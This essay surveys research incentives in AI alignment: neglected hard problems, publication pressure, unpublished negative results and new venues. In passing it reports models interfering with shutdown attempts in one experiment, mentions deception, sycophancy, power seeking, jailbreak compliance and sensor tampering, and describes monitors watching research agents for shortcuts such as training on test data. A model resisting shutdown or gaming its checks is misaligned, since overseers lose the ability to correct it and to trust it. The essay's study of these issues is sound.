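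Wentworth adds three other causes:

- **Companies** prefer convenient views. An imaginary chief executive who wants to win the race to AGI hears from two safety thinkers and adopts the ideas of the one who seems less opposed to racing.
- **Researchers flinch.** Carol starts on Alice's problem and realises that a model could tamper with the sensors that people use to check on it. She sees nowhere to begin, turns back to something easier within seconds, and finds a justification afterwards.
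- **Recruitment** has relied on effective altruism clubs at universities, whose members are mostly ordinary science and engineering undergraduates. Wentworth thinks the hard problems need roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, though he himself has only an undergraduate degree.

None of this requires competition between researchers. If nobody else were working on Alice's problem, she would still have nothing to show her funder, and Carol would still be stuck. A strict priority rule would even hurt Bob, because other people also work on debate and one of them might publish his result first. He keeps his grant because funders pay for visible progress whether or not it came first. Wentworth therefore supports the claim that the field favours quick, easily judged work, but he attributes this to something other than credit for being first.

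Models of crowding predict that some people will move to a neglected problem once the easy one gets crowded. His account also shows a gap in these models, because Alice chose the neglected problem but couldn't work on it long enough to solve it.

### Prestige and closeness to power

*What just happened?* (2026), a post by a researcher who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, describes a different temptation, the "pragmatic alignment" that took over at the big companies. According to the post, researchers justified projects by their expected effects on the future and almost never challenged powerful people who misused such arguments.

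One example is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model browse the web. Some researchers joined it to help with alignment, reasoning that a model that could look things up would be more honest. According to the post, ChatGPT then inherited much of WebGPT's code. The post argues that so many futures are possible that people can always find one in which their preferred project helps, and that they prefer projects that bring money, prestige and proximity to power.

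The writer admits that the last of these was a large part of why they joined OpenAI. They also found that they had once downvoted a post about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, probably because they feared alienating OpenAI.

The race in this story is between companies to build AI. A researcher can get prestige from working on the world's most powerful model without being first to discover anything. The work that attracted these people was also mostly large-scale engineering, and a theory about publication dates and leaderboards doesn't explain its appeal very well.

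### Choosing problems that can be solved

Many researchers reject Wentworth's premise. In a later review of *The Field of AI Alignment*, one critic calls much of what Wentworth describes "correct prioritization by tractability" and says Wentworth mostly complains about other people's taste. But the critic agrees that people at AI companies have an incentive to think alignment is easy.

The objection about tractability is strong. If one problem is ten times as important as another but a researcher is a hundred times less likely to make progress on it, they should usually choose the other. Wentworth himself says Alice was making no progress at all, so her move may have been sensible. The field loses only if she would have made progress with another year, or if nobody more suitable takes her place. Wentworth would say this is why the field should recruit physicists, but according to the same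 review, he is wrong about the technical background of people in the MATS training programme.

Other critics point to the history of language models. Some researchers used to insist that neural networks only imitated the surface of language and that real progress would need a theory of meaning. Many academics also paid little attention to GPT-2 and early work on scaling because making a model bigger wasn't novel. This taste for novelty, which is close to the priority rule, led people to undervalue simple empirical work that turned out to be very important. Rewarding novelty can therefore crowd out empirical work as well as conceptual work.

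Wentworth replied that poor work is common in every field, but that the trouble in alignment is that the poor work spreads instead of the good. He made a partial exception for interpretability, the biggest category in most counts of safety papers. He thought it would plausibly be on track if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

A more favourable reviewer of the post finds its account of flinching insightful but questions its view that alignment is one big problem. The reviewer thinks people with good research taste can do great work by following their curiosity, even if they never aim directly at the core problem. If so, a funder who required a link to the core problem could do as much damage as one who required a benchmark score.

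### Does writing papers improve the work?

A commenter called Simon states the hypothesis about academic incentives most directly, in a reply to the Effective Altruism Forum post *The role of academia in AI Safety*. He says academics have to publish papers, so they study what they can do with current systems and pick subproblems "that don't take that long to solve", without trying to understand the core difficulties.

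The need for papers would push researchers toward shorter projects even without rivals. A student who must finish three papers in a five-year PhD will avoid a problem that takes four years, however few people work on it. Rivals would add to the pressure, because a longer project gives them more time to publish first. If the risk of being scooped were 10% a year, a four-year project would face a 34% risk. Conceptual projects may have fewer direct rivals, though, which would offset some of the added risk.

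The post argues for more academic work, on the grounds that writing papers forces people to give concrete solutions to concrete problems and brings them feedback. It also suggests that vagueness keeps excellent researchers away from alignment. It concedes that academia is slow, too concerned with credentials and prone to "publication races to the bottom". One commenter thought the community should build the field's equivalent of ImageNet, the image-recognition contest, and leave academics to find the equivalent of AlexNet, the neural network that won it.

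In reply to Simon, the post's author accepts that people will sometimes focus on the measure and neglect the goal, but thinks this would still be better than being unable to measure much progress. Another commenter, Lukas, doubts that anyone can usefully simplify a problem in a field that hasn't settled on its basic concepts. Whoever managed it might already have done the hardest part. On that view, the person who states the problem well deserves at least as much credit as the first team to solve it.

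They also disagree about academia's record. One critic says that researchers outside universities had made a disproportionate share of the progress in mechanistic interpretability, even though the field had been well defined for at least two years. The author answers that SHAP and LIME, two methods for explaining a model's predictions, came from universities.

One attempt to estimate whether academia contributes more to alignment than the alignment community admits relied on counting people, because nobody had a good measure of the value of their work. The answer depends on how much useful work people do when they aren't trying to prevent a catastrophe. One commenter thought the wrong motive might make work 10% less useful, but wouldn't have been very surprised if it made work 98% less useful. If there were ten such academics for every dedicated alignment researcher, they would do 90% of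 the useful work with a 10% reduction and 17% with a 98% reduction.

Krueger's 2023 criticism of researchers who avoid machine learning conferences led to a similar dispute. Objectors said that conference papers take time away from research, and that having to fit a conference would change what some people studied. A blog post is much quicker to write, and other researchers can cite a preprint that no conference has accepted.

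Defenders of publishing thought researchers shouldn't consider only their own interests when deciding whether to publish. A paper's author puts in most of the effort, while other people get most of the benefit, so researchers who decide this way will publish too little. They also suspected that some forum posts presented as progress would immediately fail peer review because they repeated work the posters hadn't read. An outsider gave the example of forum discussions that applied the mathematics of complex systems to language models as though nobody had tried it before.

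The demand for novelty does some good, because a reviewer who asks whether an idea is new can save its author from spending a year on something others have already worked out. But the objectors fairly answered that jobs and grants go to people with visible signs of progress, and a paper can be such a sign without containing much. So researchers may publish too little of what would help others while putting too much effort into papers that help their careers. Both sides saw some merit in preprints, which take less time than conference papers but bring less feedback.

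### How far to trust these explanations

Wentworth admits that he is speculating about other people's thinking and that they would call him unfair. The admission in *What just happened?* is better evidence because it concerns the writer's own motives, but it comes from one person who has since turned against the companies.

One commenter on Wentworth's post, who had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety, said the vast majority did comfortable, tractable work. Another thought about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked useful for the big problem. They may have been describing different parts of the field or using different standards for good work.

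The people who could say most about hard problems may have left alignment research. If Wentworth is right, they ran out of money or moved to policy, and the researchers who remain to be asked will tend to think their own problems are worth working on.

Alignment researchers say little about being first, which is also hard to interpret. They may not like to admit that they want credit, or may not notice that they do. But structural biologists readily told Hill and Stein that they expected to be scooped, so scientists do talk about it when asked. A researcher could ask alignment researchers a similar question, telling half to imagine a rival team and half to imagine none, and compare the projects they choose.

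Personal accounts can show that a pressure exists for some people and suggest what to look for. If Wentworth is right, people start on hard problems and leave them at about the time their first grant ends. If fear of losing a race were the main cause, they would be more likely to leave when a rival published. Grant records and publication dates could help distinguish these explanations in a way that more essays about the state of the field can't.

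### Automated researchers

Cheap automated research could change these incentives, most obviously for problems where progress can be scored. In an Anthropic Fellows Program study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and set them to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

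Five agents worked on each failure at once. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method and wrote a short paper about that method before seeing any results. A separate monitor then checked the code for banned shortcuts, such as training on the test data. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, received a score, posted it where the other agents could read it, and started again. This went on for up to 48 hours.

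The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, would get 0.5. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, which the study combined with a geometric mean. Results of 0.9 and 0.1 on two benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3, so an agent couldn't do well by fixing one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

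The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger. In longer conversations with an automated auditor, the trained models behaved better in almost every comparison.

For a human comparison, the team collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years' experience in technical AI safety and had all written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. At the study's rates, running five agents for that long cost about $130 in model fees, excluding GPUs, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

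Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas in response to a score. The automated result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, compared with about four human ideas per failure. If all the methods were equally good and scores varied only by chance, the best of 150 would still typically beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations. The gains on unseen benchmarks show that the automated methods worked, but the size of their lead over the humans is uncertain.

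The study's check for lost abilities was also coarse. It rejected a method only if a model got clearly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions, and a drop of less than about 11 points would usually pass. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

These agents have no careers, and they shared their results after every attempt, yet they still crowded together. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, and for power seeking 95% did. Researchers can evidently crowd without competing for credit, if they read the same literature and pursue the same score. (The agents learned from human writing, so they may have picked up some human habits too.)

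In two extra runs, a judge had to agree that a method was novel. This made the winning methods more unusual than the human ideas, and they scored as well as or better than those from the normal runs. In the longer conversations, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Requiring novelty can therefore keep methods from clustering around similar ideas without lowering scores, but it doesn't reliably produce methods that work in other settings.

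Human guidance didn't help much either. The 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 runs without one. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 for about 60 hours. The resulting model scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released version. These results all concern failures that people already know how to measure.

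### What happens when scores are cheap

In an essay on automating alignment research from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people judge it. In "number go up" work, they look at a score. In normal science, they have to interpret experiments, but they can test the predictions an interpretation makes. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue about it.

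Chen's agents were doing the first kind. Carlsmith expects normal science to be harder to automate but still manageable, because people have a good record of judging it. He is most worried about conceptual research, where experts disagree for decades. AI systems might give answers there that flatter the people judging them or that nobody knows how to assess. His category doesn't include all conceptual work. Other people can check a theorem, for example, so automated researchers might take over theorems fairly early.

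If machines can get good scores cheaply, human researchers could move towards conceptual work. Once $130 in fees buys a better method, finding one shows less skill, so a human who does should get less credit. In the example of ten researchers and two problems, suppose machines always solved the easy problem first but couldn't attempt the hard one. All ten people would then move to the hard problem, and the chance of someone solving it would rise from 10% to 65%.

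That depends on somebody recognising a good answer. Chen's agents wrote 1,601 short papers, equal to about 8% of the number of full submissions ICLR received this year. A conference can use a machine to check their scores, but humans still have to decide which methods matter. AI systems can easily write conceptual papers too, and those can't be sorted by score, so the volume of papers could do most harm to the work that Carlsmith worries about. Reviewers with too little time might then rely on authors' reputations, which would make it harder for a newcomer with a good idea to get noticed.

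Carlsmith thinks automation could also help solve the problem of judging. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on ways for people to supervise AI systems, such as having AIs criticise each other's arguments. They could also study whether a model that is honest on questions people can check stays honest on questions they can't. Some conceptual questions will become experimental as models improve, as parts of the debate about deceptive AI already have. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI systems as good as the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances, though he expects making a superintelligence safe will need more conceptual work.

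Automation could also keep people out of the field. Newcomers often rely on a small, quick project to show what they can do, and benchmark results are among the easiest to judge. If machines make such results nearly useless as a sign of skill, some people who might have gone on to conceptual work may never get their first grant.

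## Unpublished and negative results in alignment research

Counts of published papers leave out projects that researchers finished but never reported. To count them, a researcher needs a list of studies compiled before anyone knew the results. Social scientists have had such a list for years, but nobody seems to have published a similar count for alignment.

### A file drawer that researchers could count

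TESS (Time-sharing Experiments in the Social Sciences) is a US programme that runs survey experiments for academics who win a competition. Reviewers reject more than three quarters of the proposals, the samples have to be large enough to detect a real effect, and nearly all the experiments used the same survey firm. Bad design is therefore an unlikely reason for one of these studies to go unpublished.

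Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, traced 221 of the 249 experiments that TESS ran between 2002 and 2012. They searched for papers, then emailed researchers about more than 100 studies for which the search had found nothing. They called a result strong if the data supported all or most of the researchers' hypotheses, and null if the data supported few or none.

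| | Null results | Mixed results | Strong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never written up | 65% | 12% | 4% |
| Written up but not published | 15% | 39% | 34% |
| Published | 21% | 49% | 62% |

Null results made up 22% of the experiments but only 9% of the published ones. Most of this gap comes from researchers who never wrote a paper. Among the studies that were written up, 59% of those with null results were published, compared with 64% of those with strong results. However, only 17 null studies were written up, and they may have been the most publishable.

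Franco and colleagues asked authors what had happened to their studies, and 26 who had left a null result unwritten explained why in some detail. Fifteen thought nobody would publish it, even if they found it interesting themselves. Nine had moved on to other projects. The other two had later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples. None gave a possible benefit to rivals as their main reason, although the question left them free to mention it.

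This file drawer has since shrunk. *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, a follow-up on later TESS projects, reports that scholars still leave null results unwritten, but much less often than in the previous decade. The newer projects coincided with a movement for more open science. It isn't obvious that social scientists became less competitive in those years, so the change probably had more to do with how they regarded null results than with weaker competition to be first.

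Other kinds of count also show very few null results. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used language models to read about 100,000 political science articles. Among those that relied on statistics, fewer than 2% had an abstract that reported only null findings. Some papers may report null results in the body but mention only what worked in the abstract.

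The TESS numbers may not apply to alignment. A TESS experiment is one large study with a fixed design, while a machine learning researcher may try ten versions of a method in an afternoon and keep one. Nobody would expect ten papers from that, so people would have to agree on what counts as a study before comparing the two fields.

### What alignment researchers report

A list of publications doesn't show how many projects went unpublished. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists 14 outputs for Google DeepMind, but outsiders don't know how many projects the company's researchers started. A training programme such as MATS could produce a more complete list, because it knows what its participants set out to do. Someone could then follow up each project two years later, as Franco and colleagues did.

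So far the evidence is mostly testimony. Conjecture, an alignment company founded in March 2022, wrote in *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) that talking to many interpretability researchers had convinced it there was "a wealth of knowledge in short experiments and unpublished research".

Conjecture said its publication delays came from spending too long polishing papers, partly because it overestimated how much this would help it raise money and partly because its staff didn't want to embarrass themselves. Its explanation didn't involve rivals, and a race for priority should instead have led it to publish work before it had matured. The company promised to publish faster, even if some of the results were "stupid".

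One interpretability researcher gathered that being scooped in academia makes work less impressive and harder to publish, which discourages people from discussing partial results in public. The researcher thought organisations outside academia had an advantage because most of their staff don't want academic careers. The researcher's account of academia was second-hand, however, and less worry about being scooped evidently wasn't enough to get results written up. The researcher admitted to having set a lower bar for writing up small findings and then mostly procrastinating anyway.

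*So You Want to Contribute to AI Governance Research* gives a more direct, first-hand account of being scooped in AI governance, the study of how institutions should manage AI. The researcher had a policy background and was trying to enter the field without a job in it. They chose a question about AI and biosecurity from a published list, talked to several experts and mapped the relevant regulations. They dropped the project after learning that someone at another organisation was already working on almost the same topic. That work wasn't public, and none of the experts had known about it.

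Aaron Scher, who was then reading applications for AI governance research jobs, replied that he wouldn't count it much against a piece of work if something similar had come out at the same time, as long as the work added something new and showed no sign of plagiarism. He also thought several teams working separately on a question often produced better work overall. If other employers agree with him, being first gives applicants only a small advantage in hiring. Structural biologists overestimated how much being scooped would hurt them, and newcomers to AI governance may be doing the same.

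His reply didn't help this newcomer much, because the newcomer had only done preparatory work and had nothing distinct to show. Fellowships often ask for earlier research, but newcomers often need a fellowship to get the mentoring for that research. The loss came more from secrecy than from a race. If the other organisation had announced its topic, the newcomer could have picked a different question on the first day.

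Most complaints about rediscovery concern published work, so they aren't evidence of a large file drawer of unpublished results. When natural language processing researchers say that newcomers to interpretability reinvent old methods, they mean published methods that the newcomers hadn't read about or hadn't recognised under another name. More publishing won't fix that. Better evidence of a file drawer would be several groups learning, after one of them finally reports a failure, that they had all had the same one.

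### A failure that Google DeepMind published

A language model represents a piece of text internally as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is meant to re-express that list as a few active features, each ideally standing for one concept. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, discussed how sparse autoencoders had been the field's biggest bet and had not lived up to early hopes.

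Nanda's team had worked heavily on sparse autoencoders, but had no list of a model's true concepts to check the features against. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore tested the method on the practical task of detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. They compared it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each of the model's internal numbers.

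The team used 4,046 training examples. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, and some harmless ones contained alarming text, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The important test used 3,850 further examples from different sources, with jailbreaks that the classifiers hadn't seen. The team expected sparse autoencoders to do better on this test, because a classifier that used only a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn chance patterns in the training data.

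The reverse happened:

- **The linear probe** was nearly perfect. On the unfamiliar examples, it scored a random harmful request above a random harmless one about 99.9% of the time.
- **A single feature** from the autoencoder couldn't even fit the training examples.
- **About 20 features together** fitted the training examples and did well on similar ones, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones.

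The team thought its autoencoders might be at a disadvantage because their training data included no real chatbot conversations. Retraining them on conversations closed only about half the gap.

The comparison was also slightly unfair to the autoencoder. Looking through its features, the researchers noticed that one of the best at separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. The harmless examples included questions and the harmful ones were all instructions, so a classifier could have succeeded by spotting punctuation. The researchers fixed the data, which presumably helped the linear probe too, so the scores did not reflect the autoencoder's role in finding the problem.

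The team decided to give this line of research a lower priority and speculated that the field had put too much into it. It said the experiment wouldn't have been enough on its own. Other groups had reported similarly disappointing results. One example is a paper by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025). *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested the method on a wide range of datasets and remarked that there were "surprisingly few negative results" on whether sparse autoencoders help with practical tasks. For such a popular method, that suggests some negative results went unpublished, though perhaps few people had run the comparison properly. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels say they "really wanted" sparse autoencoders to win, and that promising results repeatedly misled them until they found a strong enough simple method to compare with.

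Kantamneni's paper came out in February 2025, a month before DeepMind's report. The two negative results supported each other, because a second failure makes it less likely that the first team made a mistake. They weren't fully independent, since Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both. Under a strict priority rule, DeepMind's result would have lost most of its value by coming second. If negative results typically support each other this way, researchers lose less by coming second with a failure than with a success, and fear of being scooped is a poor reason to leave a failure unpublished.

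### Who could afford to publish it

DeepMind's researchers didn't think their work testing autoencoders was "a good fit for turning into a paper" and posted it on a forum as a set of short notes. An earlier set included negative results that didn't yet meet the team's bar for a paper. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) served a similar purpose and asked readers to treat the findings like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. People with salaries and established reputations can publish like this without worrying whether a hiring committee will count it. DeepMind's team had also built and released the autoencoders it tested, so readers couldn't easily blame the failure on inexperience.

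Researchers outside the companies can publish negative results too. ICML accepted the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, whose lead authors were at MIT. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, written by a researcher on sabbatical, describes several small projects with mostly negative results. One project tested whether language models multiply numbers using a version of a trigonometric trick that they use for addition. Some readers objected to the word "failed" because the results were still informative, so the next instalment was called *My Minor AI Safety Research Projects (Q3 2025)*. It left out the researcher's main project, with the safety organisation Redwood Research, which wanted to keep a high bar for publication.

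Readers liked DeepMind's report. A LessWrong curator commented that they were promoting it partly because it reported negative results and partly because the team had changed its plans in response. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks was grateful for the experiments but disagreed with the conclusion. Marks thought that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not outperform a linear probe at this task, so the result showed more about the limits of interpretability in general than about this tool. That is a serious objection, and DeepMind's researchers had themselves become unsure whether an ideal autoencoder should have outperformed the probe. They still counted the result against the method because people want to be able to detect harmful intent.

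The warm reception may not be typical. Hundreds of people worked on interpretability, and many had a stake in sparse autoencoders, so the failure was news. A student who shows that an obscure method doesn't work can expect much less attention. Another comment on the same post described a 2023 comparison of simple methods, done before sparse autoencoders became popular, that appeared only as one figure in a much larger paper. Its author thought in hindsight that the comparison might have deserved its own paper, because the field had gone on to underrate simple methods.

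Researchers may report a negative result to build trust as well as to earn credit. In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda described an experiment in which models interfered with attempts to shut them down while they were solving maths problems. A colleague read the models' written reasoning and found that they were confused about which instruction mattered more. When the prompt said that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing the problems, the resistance stopped completely. Nanda wanted to be able to tell decision-makers when a result that looked alarming was no cause for concern, so that they would believe his team when it did raise an alarm.

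### Other reasons for silence

Competitors may hide a dead end so that rivals keep wasting time on it, as Akcigit and Liu's model predicts. If this is the main reason alignment researchers don't report dead ends, they should be most secretive when a close rival is working on the same method, and should start sharing them once the race is over. Other explanations for their silence predict different patterns.

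Writing up results takes time. *Beyond Publication Bias* (Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues, 2026) describes an economics experiment that tested whether help with writing up results makes a difference. It covered randomised trials whose researchers had recorded their hypotheses in a public registry. Eight or nine years later, 58% of the hypotheses still had no reported result.

They then contacted the researchers behind 266 studies, divided at random into three groups. One group got an email and a blank form for reporting results. The second got a form that already listed their hypotheses and any results the team had found. The third got the filled-in form plus an offer of 30 hours of research assistance or $1,500. The blank form had no effect on how many results became available. The filled-in form raised the share of results available by about 6 percentage points, and the extra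 offer added nothing. Researchers on six studies used the assistants, and nobody followed up on the money.

So paying for a write-up may do little, at least after so many years. But the filled-in form also saved the authors work, so the experiment doesn't show that effort is unimportant. The tedious first hour may be what stops people. Alignment may soon provide another test, since AI can now draft a report from a researcher's notes. If writing is the main obstacle, reports of failures should become much more common even if competition stays as fierce.

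Null results were also no more common among the newly reported results from the economists' file drawer than among those already available, 64% of which were null. Where authors explained why a result was missing, about half the hypotheses came from studies in which the intervention failed or never happened, or in which nobody collected the data.

Failures are hard to interpret. As an invented example, suppose an idea has a 50% chance of being sound, and unsound ideas always fail. An expert team can get a sound idea to work 90% of the time, and a beginner 20% of the time. If the experts fail, the chance that the idea is sound falls to 9%, but if the beginner fails, it falls only to 44%. A beginner who doesn't report the failure is therefore withholding very little information, and may also be avoiding embarrassment.

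Even experts struggle to tell why a method failed. After retraining their autoencoders and checking several versions, Smith and colleagues still couldn't say whether the method was fundamentally wrong for the job or just needed improvement. Showing convincingly that a method fails can take more work than showing that it succeeds, because a success at least shows that the method can work.

Offering anonymous publication could help show whether researchers withhold negative results out of embarrassment or rivalry. Anonymity protects an author's reputation, but rivals still learn what failed. Researchers who are afraid of looking incompetent should therefore be more willing to publish anonymously, while those protecting a lead should still refuse. Researchers who want some return on their effort would also refuse, because anonymous publication earns them no credit.

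**Companies review what their staff publish.** A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff went through papers and blog posts looking for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than whether the work was sound. A former OpenAI researcher also said the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI would be than for discussing its downsides.

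The employee said that people avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. If so, the biggest effect of company review is that some experiments are never run, which leaves no unpublished results to find. Following a known set of studies, as Franco did with TESS, would miss this effect. This was one anonymous person's account of one company, but the incentive is easy to understand.

Company review is likely to hold back results that make the company or its products look bad, whether or not a rival is close to the same result. It has much less reason to block a report that a research tool failed. DeepMind's report fits that pattern, and it also found that a cheap way to detect harmful requests worked, which was good news for a company that sells chatbots. Comparing what the same researchers publish before and after leaving a company would be informative, although people who leave over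 publication rules aren't typical.

Some results go unpublished because organisations think they could be dangerous. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made its new research private by default, partly because it worried about helping people build powerful AI sooner. In 2022 Conjecture adopted an internal policy on information hazards that was binding on all employees, and published it in the hope that others would follow. By that November no other organisation had publicly committed to anything similar.

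In 2023 researchers on the Alignment Forum debated whether this concern should cover interpretability, since understanding a model better may also help people make it more powerful. Two papers on more capable models had already cited Anthropic's interpretability work as a main motivation. The post that started the debate proposed sending risky findings first to a few trusted people and publishing the rest widely. In response, one researcher wanted to publish almost everything, another wanted a large community that shared work freely among its members but not with outsiders, and two thought that work too risky to publish was often not worth doing.

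Fear of misuse should mostly keep successful results unpublished, because a method that makes models stronger is dangerous, while learning that a method doesn't work rarely helps anyone do harm. It is therefore a poor explanation for missing negative results, except where an organisation keeps all its research private. Fear of misuse also affects private sharing differently from concern about priority. A researcher worried about misuse shows a risky result to trusted colleagues in the same area, whereas one worried about priority would avoid those colleagues because they are often the people best placed to publish it first.

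Researchers often share negative results only in private circles. Newcomers usually aren't in those circles, so they are the most likely to spend months on something that insiders already know doesn't work.

### A register of experiments

Scher had earlier considered a formal solution, in *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*. Researchers would submit their plans before running an experiment. A linked journal would promise to publish the result whatever it was, so that nobody would have to wonder whether a failure was worth writing up. (The Alignment Journal now invites negative results, though an invitation is weaker than a promise.)

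Scher hoped this would stop people from repeating one another's failed experiments. He also thought it would help automated researchers, which can read thousands of small studies that no person would have time for. Chauhan argues in *Dead Science Walking* that AI systems doing science will inherit the gaps in a literature with too few null results. A list of failed attempts might also have stopped Chen and colleagues' agents from crowding together, although nobody has tested this.

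Scher set out the idea of a register for negative results but decided that it probably wasn't a good one. Much of his doubt was about quality. A failure is only useful if the team was competent, so qualified people would have to review the entries, and they might have better uses for their time. Writing up negative results might also take researchers more effort than it was worth, especially if their peers didn't respect the journal. The register would need many researchers to take part, and it would still miss private work at companies.

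Information hazards would also be a problem. If the register left out dangerous topics, the gaps might show a newcomer where to look. Scher gave this little weight, because the same argument would count against any clear map of the field. He was more definite that preregistration must not force anyone to publish a dangerous result. But a team that registered a plan and then published nothing might reveal something by its silence.

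He was also unsure how a register would affect which problems people chose. Seeing everyone else's plans might draw researchers towards the same topics, or it might stop them from all trying the same bad idea first.

The economics registry gives another reason for doubt, since more than half of its hypotheses had no reported result after eight or nine years. Registration lets people see that a result is missing, but it doesn't make anyone report it. Scher's promise of publication would remove one obstacle, the fear of rejection, which was the most common reason researchers in Franco's study gave for not writing up their results.

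Scher preferred cheaper measures, such as well-known researchers arguing publicly for publishing negative results and funders offering small grants for writing them up. The trial by Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues makes the grants look less promising, because nobody followed up on the $1,500. It suggests funders might do better to send grantees a short form a few months after a project ends, with their original questions already filled in and a space beside each for what happened.

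## Attempts to give credit for other kinds of alignment work

If alignment researchers skip conceptual work and leave failures unreported because these earn too little credit, offering credit should lead to more conceptual work and more reports of failures. Two new venues, a set of conference proceedings and a journal, are rough tests of that idea, because nobody chose at random who could submit and because AI changed so much in the same two years that a rise in conceptual papers could have many causes.

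In 2018, the founders of the AI Alignment Forum chose to build an online forum instead of a journal or conference. Pablo (2022) quotes them on the Effective Altruism Forum as saying that two decades earlier they might have invested in one of these, but that they expected a forum to offer faster and more comprehensive peer review. Forum review has been fast, but the people behind the new venues complain that only the most popular posts get a deep expert reading, and that experts get little reward for providing one.

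### Nine papers in eight months

In 2025 the organisers of ILIAD, a conference mostly about the mathematical side of alignment, released the first issue of its proceedings (ILIAD, 2025). It contained nine workshop papers from a meeting of about 120 people in Berkeley the year before. The organisers had mainly worried that too few people would submit, but they received enough papers and were happy with the quality. Authors gave up little by taking part, since they could publish the same paper elsewhere, but they probably also gained little that a university would count. The submissions suggest that researchers already had conceptual work they wanted reviewed, but don't show that the new venue led anybody to start a project.

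The issue took more than eight months, which the organisers called "silly". They had asked people who submitted papers to review two other papers picked at random, so reviewers often judged work outside their expertise.

For the second issue, linked to the 2025 ODYSSEY conference, the organisers offered reviewers about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. ILIAD also planned to invite researchers whose papers were provisionally accepted to give a featured talk. The first reports came in promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer authors after the conference, so it may be better to pay for the whole exchange with authors than for the report alone. The organisers couldn't tell how much the money had helped, because people also had a conference deadline to meet. By April 2026 they hadn't yet paid the reviewers or asked them what they thought of the scheme.

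The organisers also offered one reviewer of each accepted paper another $100 to write a "reviewer abstract", a short guide that appears beside the authors' abstract and covers the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. They worried that authors and reviewers would fight over the wording, but there was very little conflict. With two or three reviews per paper, the whole process cost about $850 a paper.

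The Alignment Journal later reprinted some of these guides. One is about a paper on when a very wide random neural network behaves like a random function. The reviewer called the result "a fairly straightforward extension of known results" but still useful. Another reviewer warned that the proofs in a decision theory paper might disappoint readers hoping for new mathematics, then explained how the paper's definition of a fair decision problem could help researchers compare decision theories. A conference reviewer looking for novelty might have marked both papers down, but the guides let an outsider see what each author contributed.

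### A journal without benchmark papers

The Alignment Journal grew out of this experiment. In April 2026 its founders argued that existing venues served conceptual work badly. They said that machine learning conferences put too much weight on short-term capabilities, and that their reviewers come from a restricted pool, work in a rush and have little reason to try hard. They described traditional journals as slow and often unfamiliar with the alignment literature, and said workshops don't provide the formal publications that careers depend on. They didn't list being scooped among the problems. The journal therefore tests whether better judging and more recognition lead to more conceptual work, and will provide much less evidence about whether rivalry was holding it back.

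The editors of the Alignment Journal want claims whose significance survives "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". A theorem, a formal framework, or a conceptual argument that is "precise enough to be wrong" can pass this test. TruthfulQA would fail it, since little would be left without its questions. The editors reject three kinds of papers without sending them to reviewers: benchmark papers, tests of model capabilities that offer no conceptual advance, and unprincipled training methods judged mainly by performance. They welcome experiments that test a more general claim.

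The new journal could affect when researchers publish conceptual work as well as how much of it they do. In the earlier example based on Heesen's model, a team held back its definition of deception until its benchmark was ready. That team could now publish the definition by itself. But in that example, publishing early benefits the team only if the definition earns more credit than the benchmark. A paper in the new journal would therefore have to count for more than a benchmark paper at an established conference, which is a lot to expect in the journal's first few years.

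The editors also say they would like more negative results, and they list impossibility theorems, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results, and attempts to formalise an idea that failed "for an articulable reason". Most of these are theoretical. Google DeepMind's report on sparse autoencoders, probably the best-known negative result in the field, might not qualify, because the team couldn't say exactly why the method had failed. A student's failed six-month attempt to make a training method work would be even less likely to qualify. The journal may therefore get more failed proofs published but leave most failed experiments unpublished.

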